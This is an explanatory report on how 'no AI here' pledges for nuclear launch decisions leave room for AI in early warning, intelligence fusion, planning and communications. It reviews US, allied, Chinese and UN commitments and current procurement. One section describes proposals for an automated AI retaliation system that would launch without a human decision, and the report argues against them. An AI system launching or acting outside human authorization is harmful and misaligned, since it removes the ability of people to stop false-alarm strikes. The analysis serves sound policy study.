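# How "no AI here" boundaries weaken through decision support and shared infrastructure

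## How does a warning become a nuclear launch decision?

Several governments have declared that artificial intelligence must stay out of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a declaration creates an *excluded domain* (a decision or function that a rule closes to AI) and a *boundary* around it. AI is still permitted in the *upstream functions* that inform the decision, such as watching for missile launches, sorting intelligence and drafting war plans. Militaries have obvious reasons to want AI in these functions, since they involve a lot of data and sometimes very little time.

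In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this "sole authority" to conclusions that the National Security Council adopted in 1948, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024. By the time a president hears a report, sensors have picked up signals, computers have filtered them, officers have judged them, and planners have settled a list of possible responses. Any of those computers could contain AI. A president could therefore decide alone, as the rule requires, while using information that AI helped produce. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired US Air Force general Shanahan (2025) is particularly worried that the president might not know AI was involved.

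### The system around the president

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that connect the president to the weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Official doctrine divides their work into five functions, listed in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*. The table follows the definitions in Shanahan, Cortino and Murphy's *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026) and adds a last column on how each function relates to the president's choice.

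| Function | What it covers | Relation to the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Situation monitoring | Collecting and assessing information on friendly and hostile forces and on events of interest | Upstream |
| Planning | Writing and revising plans for the use of nuclear weapons | Upstream, mostly long before a crisis |
| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation when leaders consider using or moving nuclear weapons | Contains the decision, plus upstream work |
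| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to launch, stop or disable weapons | Downstream |
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces | Runs alongside, though reports on readiness feed upstream |

The third row makes a rule harder to write, because the Pentagon's definition of "decision-making" includes the assessing and consulting that come before a president says yes or no. Under that definition, a ban on AI in decision-making would cover the briefing, but a ban on AI making the decision would not. Cortino and Murphy also warn that the five functions look distinct on paper but would blur together in a crisis.

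### From launch to order

The exact procedures are secret, so most public detail comes from former officials and outside analysts. The timings below are their estimates.

If a missile leaves a silo in Russia, infrared satellites of the US Space Force detect its engine's heat, almost instantly according to Knight-Boyle and within minutes according to Cortino and Murphy. Ground stations process the signal and send it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, which the United States runs jointly with Canada; Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which is responsible for nuclear operations; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

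Now the signal has to become a judgment. The Department of Defense divides this work into four steps:

1. Surveillance, in which sensors around the world detect and identify events and report them.
2. Correlation, which combines the sensor data with intelligence on anything that might be hostile.
3. Warning, which uses automated displays, while staff confirm by voice with the sensor sites that the information is valid.
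4. Assessment, in which the NORAD commander weighs the sensor information and judges how likely it is that an attack on North America is in progress.

The commander's judgment is a real check. It also works on material that the earlier steps have already selected and arranged.

How quickly the warning reaches the president from there depends on what the attack looks like. Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that advisers first try to confirm what is happening, then more senior people join, and eventually somebody brings in the president. In a massive surprise attack, the duty officers would probably skip most of those steps and bring in the president at once. Either way, a president could hear of a possible attack a few minutes after launch, before any radar has detected it. The large warning radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom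 would pick up a long-range missile in mid-flight, roughly ten minutes after launch.

The president joins what officials call an emergency conference, a secure call on which military and civilian advisers describe the situation. Some advisers may be unreachable, and the president doesn't have to seek or follow their advice. Once the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes, the call becomes a formal nuclear decision conference, run by an officer at the Pentagon's command center.

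The STRATCOM commander would then probably brief the options. These are listed in the "black book", inside the briefcase that a military aide carries near the president at all times. A former aide compared the list to a breakfast menu at Denny's, an American diner chain. It took this simple form after President Carter complained that the original war plans were too dense to use quickly. The options start with general guidance from the president, which the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn into more specific instructions. Planners then pick targets and match weapons to them, and lawyers review the result. STRATCOM keeps revising the plans as targets appear and disappear, and Kehler told Knight-Boyle that this process runs all the time.

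A president who dislikes all the prepared options can ask for a new one, which the military calls adaptive planning. STRATCOM can plan a small strike fairly quickly, but it could not plan a new strike with hundreds of weapons in the middle of a crisis, partly because lawyers and planning staffs must review it. In the fastest scenarios, the president therefore chooses from options that other people prepared earlier with the help of whatever software they had.

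To give the order, the president reads a code from a plastic card known as the "biscuit". The code proves to the command center that the speaker is the president, but it does not launch any weapons. The center then converts the order into an Emergency Action Message, reportedly about 150 characters long, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. Knight-Boyle puts the time from spoken order to transmission at about one minute. Launch crews receive the message within seconds and compare its codes with those on a card in a locked safe. Missiles on submarines would be ready about 15 minutes after the order arrives.

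The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) on the command of nuclear forces puts the flight time at around 30 minutes for a missile from Russian territory and perhaps half that for one from a submarine near the US coast. Radar confirmation alone takes about a third of the longer flight. The service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the same subject reports that analysts estimate the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and choose, after subtracting the time for mechanical and administrative steps.

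The famous ten-minute figure describes one scenario, in which the president wants to retaliate before the attack lands. The president is not obliged to do so and, as Knight-Boyle points out, could wait for the missiles to arrive. Shanahan notes that in other kinds of crisis leaders might deliberate for days or weeks. The ten-minute scenario still matters a great deal because it is the strongest argument for putting faster software in the steps before the president's decision, and because it gives the president the least chance to ask where a conclusion came from.

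Public accounts of how other nuclear states decide to launch are less detailed than the step-by-step American account and rarely go beyond an outline. Russia has a vast Cold War system under a single decision-maker, China has a simpler and newer system, and India and Pakistan have command authorities led by their prime ministers.

### What the safeguards protect

The main technical protection against a false alarm is *dual phenomenology*, which means confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites that detect heat and radars that detect reflections of their own radio waves. A glint of sunlight that causes a false satellite detection should not affect the radar, so agreement between the two is much better evidence of an attack than two readings from the same kind of sensor.

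Sources differ on how binding dual phenomenology is, the practice of checking a warning against two independent sensor systems. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* that the US system triggers an alert only when at least two such systems detect a potential threat. Hays (2026) writes in *On the Precipice*, a study of AI and the modernization of NC3, that satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president. Knight-Boyle thinks a president under severe time pressure might order a launch before the ground radars can provide any data. The Defense Department says only that two independent sources "help clarify the operational situation". It seems safest to treat dual phenomenology as a strong rule for the people who assess warnings, but not as a constraint on the president. The protection also depends on the two streams of data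 staying independent. If one program merges them, a fault in that program can corrupt both, however different the sensors are.

A second principle, the "always/never" requirement, governs the weapons themselves. The forces must always be able to carry out a launch that the president orders, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without presidential authority. Hays calls these positive and negative control. They conflict, because every lock that prevents an unauthorized launch could also delay an authorized one. Hays notes that the designers of permissive action links, the electronic locks on most US warheads, meant them to slow the process down and leave room for human oversight.

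The always/never requirement can be met even when a launch is a mistake. Suppose a president receives a false warning, believes it and gives a valid order, and the crews authenticate the order correctly and launch. This meets the requirement as worded, because the weapons worked and the president authorized their use. The requirement protects the steps between the order and the weapon much more than the steps that lead from events in the world to the order, which include the upstream functions.

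The phrase "human in the loop" has a similar limit. Engineers usually distinguish three arrangements. With a human *in* the loop, an action cannot proceed until a person approves it. With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene. A US nuclear launch has people in the loop at several stages, from the president to the pairs of officers in the missile fields.

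The path from satellite to launch order contains many decisions, so a country can truthfully promise a human in the loop for the launch even if no human takes part in filtering the warning data. Saltini and colleagues describe warning systems that automatically classify and escalate initial alerts when the data cross preset thresholds. Officers review an alert only after the system has created it, and they may never see the signals that fell just under the threshold.

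### Automation that was there already

Computers have done this kind of filtering since the 1950s. Hays dates the start to SAGE, an air defense network that used large computers to process radar data, track aircraft and guide interceptors toward them. When the first radar of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System began operating in Greenland in 1960, computers at the site processed its returns. Displays at the command centers later showed the predicted impact areas, the number of incoming missiles and a countdown in minutes to the first impact.

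Today's equivalents do more. Saltini and colleagues list algorithms that combine sensor feeds and characterize a possible threat, systems that automatically report the readiness of the nuclear forces, software that presents leaders with options and their consequences, and programs that write the launch message once a person has decided. All of these operate close to a launch decision, though Saltini and colleagues say none of them makes one.

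Traditionally, this kind of software has been rule-based. An engineer writes down the conditions, such as a heat signature above a certain level or a path of a certain shape, and the program applies them. The rules may be bad, but a reviewer can read them, and the same input gives the same result every time.

In machine learning, by contrast, developers show a program many examples, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its answers fit them. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and often nobody can state it. Its reliability depends on how closely a new case resembles the examples, which is a problem for nuclear warning because there are no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack. Language models are a form of machine learning that trains on enormous quantities of text and produces text. They could summarize intelligence reports or draft a list of options, so they can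 be used in the language-based parts of the process that older automation hardly touched.

The distinction is clear enough in principle but hard to apply from outside. Saltini and colleagues mention a missile defense radar, the AN/TPY-2, that uses "algorithms" to tell a warhead from other objects. That word could refer to written rules or a trained model. An upgrade could replace one with the other, and the operator's screen might look the same.

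"No AI here" is therefore already ambiguous, because both "AI" and "here" can be read broadly or narrowly. If "AI" means any program that classifies and recommends, and "here" means everything that shapes what the president sees, the United States crossed the boundary more than sixty years ago. On a narrower reading, where "AI" means machine learning and "here" means only the act of ordering a launch, the boundary is intact and would remain so even if every upstream function used a trained model.

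Experts disagree about AI's integration into NC3. In July 2025, Saltini and colleagues thought it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI was under way. Two months later, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, though he thought it would almost certainly enter neighboring systems. Some of this disagreement is about secret facts. The rest is probably about where NC3 ends, which is not obvious because it includes 250 systems, many of which also serve conventional forces.

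## What have governments ruled out, and what have they left open?

Most official pledges about AI and nuclear weapons commit governments to keeping people in control. Few exclude AI itself, so most still allow it in the upstream functions. The pledges also cover different parts of the process, and what a pledge covers often depends on one or two words.

### From "informing and executing" to "the decision"

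The broadest American wording is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy. The administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Executing" covers the steps from the order to the launch. "Informing" seems to cover earlier steps too, such as analyzing the sensor data needed to tell a president about an attack. The promise does not mention AI, so it also applies to other machines.

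The United States, the United Kingdom and France made a similar commitment that year in a joint document for the conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use.

The weakness in the three governments' promise is the word "critical". Computers already filter the warning data, and nobody approves each radar return before the software discards it or passes it on. Either the governments were already breaking their promise when they made it or, much more plausibly, they don't regard this filtering as critical. But that second reading lets each government decide which upstream functions count. A government could class a model that ranks incoming alerts as a mere filter, even if officers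 never see the alerts at the bottom of the ranking.

The US–China statement is narrower. Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) reports that the two sides affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China thus made a public commitment, as the three Western nuclear powers have, but the statement omits the words "informing" and "executing" and does not mention upstream functions.

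A month later, Congress used the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025, the annual law that sets US defense policy, to declare that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The provision lists the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. These safeguards mostly concern a different part of the process, after the president has decided. A president could rely entirely on an AI-written assessment of an attack without obviously violating this provision.

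STRATCOM returned to the subject of advice in its March 2026 testimony to Congress. It called AI "integral" to its mission and, in the same passage, promised that AI would not replace human decision-making in "advising and executing". "Advising" might mean the same as "informing", or it might be narrower, because officers advise a president, while satellites and software inform the officers. A promise not to *replace* human decision-making is also weaker than a promise to have a person approve every critical action. AI could do most of the work behind a recommendation without replacing the general who delivers it.

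USSTRATCOM's published priorities also combine these ideas. The command wants to apply AI across its work to "improve human decision-making", and it says it will not deviate from "human-in-the-loop" decisions on nuclear employment. These aims are compatible because AI can help with a decision that a person makes, and most of the pledges allow this.

| Text | What it protects | Whom it binds | Upstream functions |
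|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Informing and executing the president's decision | The US executive branch, until a president changes the policy | Covered if "critical" |
| US, British and French document, 2022 | Informing and executing the decision | Three governments, politically but not legally | Covered if "critical" |
| US–China statement, 2024 | The decision | Two governments, politically but not legally | Not mentioned |
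| US defense act for fiscal 2025 | Weapon functions, validation of messages, execution | The US government, as a statement of policy in law | Not mentioned |
| STRATCOM testimony, March 2026 | Human decision-making in advising and executing | Nobody formally; it states the command's intentions | Advice only |

Suppose a trained model merges satellite data with intelligence reports and estimates a 90 percent probability of an attack. An officer reads the number to the president, who orders a launch. This is compatible with the US–China statement and probably with the defense act. It may also be compatible with the STRATCOM testimony if the officer exercised some judgment of their own. Only the 2022 wording might rule it out, and only if the government considered merging the data critical and no person had approved the result.

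Saltini and Pan think that even a universal pledge of human control would leave most of the danger. Operators might trust a system too much, or distrust it when they should act, and other countries have no simple way to verify the pledge. They think such pledges create a false sense of security, and that governments should instead agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch. They are right that a person's presence does not guarantee a good decision, but even the narrowest pledge rules out a machine that launches on its own, which some strategists have argued for building.

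### What Washington might add

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a Congressional Research Service explanation that this does not mean manual control. A person can assess the situation and deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. Senior officials normally review such a weapon before formal development and again before deployment, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the requirements when there is an urgent military need.

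The directive applies to weapon systems. A program that only sorts warning data or drafts options for a president doesn't select targets or fire weapons, so it would probably fall outside the directive, however much it influenced a decision to launch.

Congress has mainly asked for information about the directive. The Pentagon must brief the defense committees within 30 days of any change to it, report each year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and give notice of any waiver within 30 days. The waiver notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. The Pentagon could therefore loosen the rules by revising the directive, but it would have to tell the committees. In July 2026, while Congress was still negotiating the fiscal 2027 defense act, Basumallik and colleagues noted that the drafts included provisions on autonomous weapons policy, AI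 procurement and adversaries' AI capabilities.

A separate bill, S. 4656, comes closer to covering the upstream functions. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it on June 2, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) defines a class of "high-consequence" AI applications, such as any use relating to NC3, decision support in time-sensitive operations, and critical logistics.

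This is less comprehensive than it sounds, because an application only counts if the Secretary of Defense designates it, and the list of categories that the Secretary *must* designate is shorter. The list's nuclear entry covers AI that selects targets for a nuclear weapon or executes its launch or detonation. Another entry covers intelligence fusion (combining reports from many sources into one assessment) when it supports lethal targeting. A model that helps decide whether an attack on North America is under way does not clearly belong to either category. The Secretary could designate it under the bill's catch-all for systems whose failure risks death or "strategic surprise", but would also have an argument for leaving it out.

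For designated applications, a top official would have to confirm in writing that the department had tested the system, documented its known limitations, given trained operators a way to override it and arranged to keep logs. Congress would get notice 15 days before the first deployment or, in extraordinary circumstances, up to 48 hours afterward. The bill's oversight section would let the department use AI to select nuclear targets if it met these conditions.

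### The vote at the United Nations

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demanded that people keep control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, whether or not they contain AI. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on using nuclear weapons.

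This covers more than the US–China statement, because it applies to whole systems. The preamble also describes upstream dangers more directly than the other pledges do. The Assembly was concerned that AI could produce misleading outputs, distort the environment in which people decide and shorten the time they have to respond. The resolution assumes that some nuclear command systems will contain AI and calls for people to supervise them, but it doesn't prohibit AI in those systems. It is also a recommendation, because the Assembly cannot bind its members on such matters even when it "demands" something.

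The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of these are among the world's nine nuclear-armed states. The other three, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against the resolution, but according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, every nuclear weapons state either opposed it or abstained.

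The United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution on human control of nuclear weapons, even though they had promised such control themselves. The American vote is partly explained by US objections to a companion resolution on military AI in general. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the US delegation's warning that the companion resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralized control over a critical technology. The United States had supported a similar resolution the year before. Klare sees the American vote on the nuclear resolution as consistent with this new outlook, though the delegation was talking about the companion resolution.

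This can't explain the French and British votes, because neither country voted against the companion resolution or abstained when it passed by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. They must have objected to something specific in the nuclear text. The more likely reasons are its repeated references to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, its demand for oversight of entire command systems, and its request that governments publish their policies and report to international forums on how they apply them. Given their own pledge, they probably did not object to the principle of human control.

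The NPT has been less productive. Three nuclear powers made their pledge through its review process in 2022, but Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) reports that the 2026 Review Conference failed to address the issue of AI and nuclear weapons.

The most recent appeal came on December 4, 2026, at the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty's 75 parties called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about the use of AI in nuclear command. *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report published by WSB Radio, notes that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The appeal shows that many governments are worried, but it does not bind any nuclear-armed state.

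### Russia's position

In 2025, the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz listed China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States as the countries that had made policy commitments to limit AI and automation in nuclear command. Russia is the most important country missing from that list, which also omits India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

At the UN, Russia opposed the nuclear resolution, the companion resolution on military AI and another on lethal autonomous weapons. In November 2026, a General Assembly committee adopted Russia's own draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that the draft leaves out military uses of AI.

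None of this amounts to a Russian claim that machines should decide on nuclear war. Russia's vote against the nuclear resolution can't prove that it holds this view, because the United States, Britain and France also voted against it. But those three countries have made separate pledges that other governments can quote back to them. Russia's position matters especially because the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system meant to guarantee retaliation if the leadership died.

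### The argument for letting a machine retaliate

Some people think the United States should have something like Perimeter. In 2019, the deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the online magazine *War on the Rocks* that the country might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They repeated the argument in a second article.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarizes the reasoning for automating nuclear retaliation. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond to an attack. An enemy that believes it can cripple the command system before the president gives an order has a reason to strike first. Automatic retaliation removes that reason because it doesn't depend on the president surviving or deciding in time.

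This is a serious argument about deterrence, and it follows from the "always" half of the always/never requirement. It is much weaker on the "never" half, because a system that can retaliate without a president can also retaliate against a false alarm. Early warning systems have raised false alarms before. People caught them, and the lack of data on real attacks would handicap any machine that replaced those people. A machine could also act too quickly for anyone to correct it. Schwartz and Horowitz give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading wiped roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but a country might not recover from a nuclear strike.

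An enemy might also interfere with the system. In war games that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with officers, officials and academics, many players who could exploit a cyber vulnerability in an opponent's nuclear command did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. A vulnerable automatic system might create the temptation to strike first that it is supposed to remove.

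Even people who want more AI in nuclear forces tend to reject automated launch. Cox and Williams, who argue that AI can strengthen nuclear stability, insist that accountable people must make the moral judgment about using the weapons. Lowther and McGiffin could point out that people would still design an automated system, switch it on and perhaps keep a way to override it. But those people would be making the decision before the attack, when nobody knows what it will look like or whether the warning will be correct.

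### Could automation make a threat work?

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state might instead automate its nuclear weapons to blackmail others. It is hard to threaten a nuclear-armed country credibly because everybody knows that carrying out the threat would be close to suicidal. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window gains an advantage, because the other driver now knows who will have to swerve. An automated launch system might give a state the same advantage.

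They tested this with three preregistered experiments in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. In the baseline version, the warning did not explicitly mention nuclear weapons. Participants then read a version with an explicit nuclear threat, which had two variants. People kept control of the launch in one variant, while in the other Russia's AI would launch automatically if its sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both variants added that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

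When the threat was explicit in the first experiment, the share of participants who thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 to 56 percent. Support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 percent. The table compares the two explicit threats to show what automation added.

| Participants | Would Russia carry out the threat? | Should NATO back down? | Might Russia launch by accident? |
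|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Estimated probability 12.3 points higher with automation | 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9% without automation | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | 39.1% against 38.5%, no significant difference | Slightly more opposition to crossing the line: 0.18 points on a seven-point scale | No significant difference |

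The first experiment was the most likely to show an advantage for automated threats, because its text stated outright that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later two experiments. The politicians then thought a launch was equally likely under either threat, but were still somewhat less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have felt that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

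These results are suggestive, and the effect among politicians is small. The members of Parliament were answering a survey about a fictional crisis, with no allies to consult and no intelligence reports of their own. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz summarize the study as showing that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. That holds for the first experiment, but the politicians, who are the group closest to real decision-makers, did not find the automated threat significantly more credible.

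Schwartz and Horowitz consider automated launch incredibly dangerous and don't recommend it, but they worry that another government might be tempted by it. They suggest international limits on AI and automation in nuclear command as one response.

This temptation applies only to the launch decision, and only to a government willing to automate it openly. The threat is useless unless the target knows about the machine and believes it is switched on, so the state would have to give up human control in public. Governments have no comparable reason to publicize AI in warning, intelligence or planning, and they can add it there without breaking most of their promises.

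## Where is AI already used around the nuclear decision?

American early warning already uses AI, at least if "AI" includes programs that follow written rules. There is less public evidence that it uses trained models. Much of that evidence comes from procurement notices and speeches, which show what the military wants more reliably than what it has installed.

On February 27, 2025, about 30 people from government, think tanks, universities and philanthropy discussed AI in nuclear command, control and communications at a one-day unclassified workshop in Washington. They broadly agreed that AI was already in parts of the system, "mainly in the areas of early warning and signals processing", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025).

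The workshop document uses "AI" in two senses. Its summary says the United States uses "classic AI", meaning programs with hand-written rules, to combine warning data from several command centers, and is probably exploring machine learning. A background paper in the same document says that AI in this context generally means machine learning, and that the military has used "narrow AI tools for years" on early warning and signals intelligence. Even taken together, these passages don't establish that trained models have been judging missile warnings for years.

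### Early warning and missile tracking

A warning program turns satellite and radar readings into alerts and tracks, which are estimates of where an object is and where it is heading. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes the programs now in service as rule-based. The software identifies a launch and its trajectory, then passes the result to human operators to validate. Mishra and Reiner add that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they can follow and predict, which may be why machine learning has been adopted slowly in warning programs.

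AI has come fairly close to the nuclear decision. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, so that operators can concentrate on credible threats. The danger is that the software could dismiss a real missile, and operators might then pay little attention to it.

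Agahi also suggests using AI to compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier ones, and to spot sensor readings that indicate a broken instrument. Fault detection looks easier to get right, because engineers can train a model on many examples of ordinary equipment failure but have no examples of a nuclear attack.

NORAD has used a tool called Pathfinder to combine data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. The data previously stayed in separate systems. Mishra and Reiner, relying on a 2021 news report, include Pathfinder in their account of nuclear early warning, but they don't show that its picture is used in NORAD's formal assessment of a missile attack.

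### Intelligence fusion

The most ambitious public plan would merge warning data with classified intelligence. In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for software to identify space and missile threats. Its request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, lists the inputs as live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports. The software would produce displays for operators, alerts with confidence scores, and data feeds for other machines. It would have to process new data within five seconds, preferably two.

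The five-second limit applies to the software, so an officer could still take longer to think. But the alerts are supposed to work with an analyst in the loop, with a person on the loop, or automatically, so the same product could be used with careful human review or with none.

The Defense Innovation Unit also wants transparent reasoning and a record of where the data came from. Both would help an adviser trace a conclusion before giving it to the president, but they may be hard to combine with the unit's aim of finding patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". An analyst can check a single radar track fairly easily, but would find it much harder to check a correlation across years of data that no person would have noticed.

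The project description does not mention nuclear command. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the project as a tool for missile defense, where operators must decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. The project was only a request for proposals, due September 24. But the software would have to work with existing command systems, some of which missile defense shares with NC3, so its output could eventually reach the people who assess an attack on North America.

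Other intelligence tools are already in use, including Project Maven, which interprets drone and satellite footage for analysts and targeting staff. Maven began as a pilot with technology companies. The Brennan Center notes that military leaders credit it with greatly reducing the time needed to find and strike targets, but that many claims about how well military AI works remain untested.

Similar image recognition can track mobile missile launchers and nuclear submarines. Mishra and Reiner also describe language software that searches diplomatic messages and intelligence reports for signs of rising tension. They write that such systems "could be and often are applied" in NC3, but they don't name a specific system. The technology exists, but it is much less clear how far nuclear intelligence staffs depend on it.

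In its March 2026 testimony, STRATCOM presented AI as a way to analyze data streams and defend networks. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that the command relies on data from the Defense Intelligence Agency to inform its leaders. If that agency used a language model to summarize its reports, the summaries could influence STRATCOM's advice even if nobody had installed AI in an NC3 system.

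### Planning and targeting

A planning tool would use target locations, the state of the available weapons and a commander's guidance to generate possible strikes for planners to consider. The attraction is speed. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes General Anthony Cotton, who then led STRATCOM, as saying in November 2024 that when a president asks for something new, he would rather promise options in "a couple of minutes" than in "a couple of hours". A month earlier, he had said that "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" were in development. He also insisted that STRATCOM would never have a WOPR, the computer that almost starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

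A recent Air Force experiment, with no stated nuclear purpose, gives some idea of what fast planning might look like. ExecutiveGov reports that two companies' AI systems produced over 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems within an hour, or about 300 per problem. A president with ten minutes could not compare 300 nuclear options, so a person or another program would have to shorten the list. Lawyers and planning staffs would still need to review a new strike, and faster software would not speed up their review.

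Evidence of AI use in nuclear targeting itself is mostly inference. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner expect AI to keep re-ranking targets and generating alternative strikes as intelligence changes, but they acknowledge that much of the system is secret and that they had to fill gaps by inference. For example, they think the next version of a US Navy data link will probably contain AI, although they note that its manufacturer, BAE Systems, does not explicitly mention AI. Their guess is reasonable, but it does not make the data link a known use of AI.

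Participants in the 2025 workshop placed planning, targeting and decision support among the higher-risk uses of AI. They thought a planning model would need a lot of data on geography, potential threats and both sides' capabilities, and that this data should come from established facts rather than theory. Such facts about an enemy's plans in a nuclear war are scarce.

### Communications and network defense

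Major General Ty Neuman, the director of strategic plans at Air Force Global Strike Command, told a conference panel in 2025 that AI should work out the "fastest and most secure pathway" for a message from the president to the forces. He was describing a future system. Such a tool would calculate a route based on the condition of the network, including signs that an enemy had compromised part of it.

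A tool that routes launch orders operates after the decision, so a mistake could delay or lose an order but can't make a president believe an attack is under way. If the military used the same tool to route messages to the president, it would also operate upstream of the decision, where it could delay a warning.

Neuman said there must be a human in the loop to make sure that the transmitted data is "exactly right". He also said a human operator could not determine the safest path when signals might be going in a hundred directions. On his account, the operator would therefore have to trust the machine's choice of route.

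AI is probably further along in network defense, where tools look for unusual activity that might indicate an intrusion and alert the staff who protect the network. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force told the same panel that AI could identify trends in cybersecurity data, and *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) gives NC3 cybersecurity as an example of continuing progress. The risk depends heavily on whether a tool can block traffic as well as raise alarms, because blocking traffic in response to a false alarm might cut off a genuine warning.

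Old equipment slows all of this down. According to the workshop summary, much of the US system was not modern enough in early 2025 to run AI in operations. Obsolete hardware may currently keep AI out of some nuclear systems more reliably than any pledge does, but the Pentagon is paying to replace it. In 2024, U.S. Strategic Command described an effort to move its older NC3 systems to modern IT infrastructure.

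### Logistics and maintenance

The Air Force must keep 400 Minuteman III missiles ready to launch, but the data it needs to maintain them is scattered across about 60 disconnected systems, including local hard drives. On July 24, 2026, it asked companies about an AI agent that could bring design drawings, maintenance records and other data into one interface. Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* (2026) reports that staff now spend many hours on tasks such as assessing when parts may need replacing.

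This is another proposal, and the Air Force says earlier attempts to centralize the data failed. The first phase would cover sensitive but unclassified information, and the project could later expand to secret data. The notice gives the agent no role in launching or operating the missiles. Separately, the Pentagon awarded a company called Air, formerly Govini, $31 million for work that includes identifying gaps in the missiles' supply chains.

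One presenter at the 2025 workshop described logistics and predictive maintenance as low risk, and most participants seem to have agreed. Some thought AI could make the weapons safer. Presenters were also less worried about AI when nobody is in a hurry and people can check its output. That makes sense for most maintenance, because if a model predicts that a pump will fail next month, a technician can inspect it.

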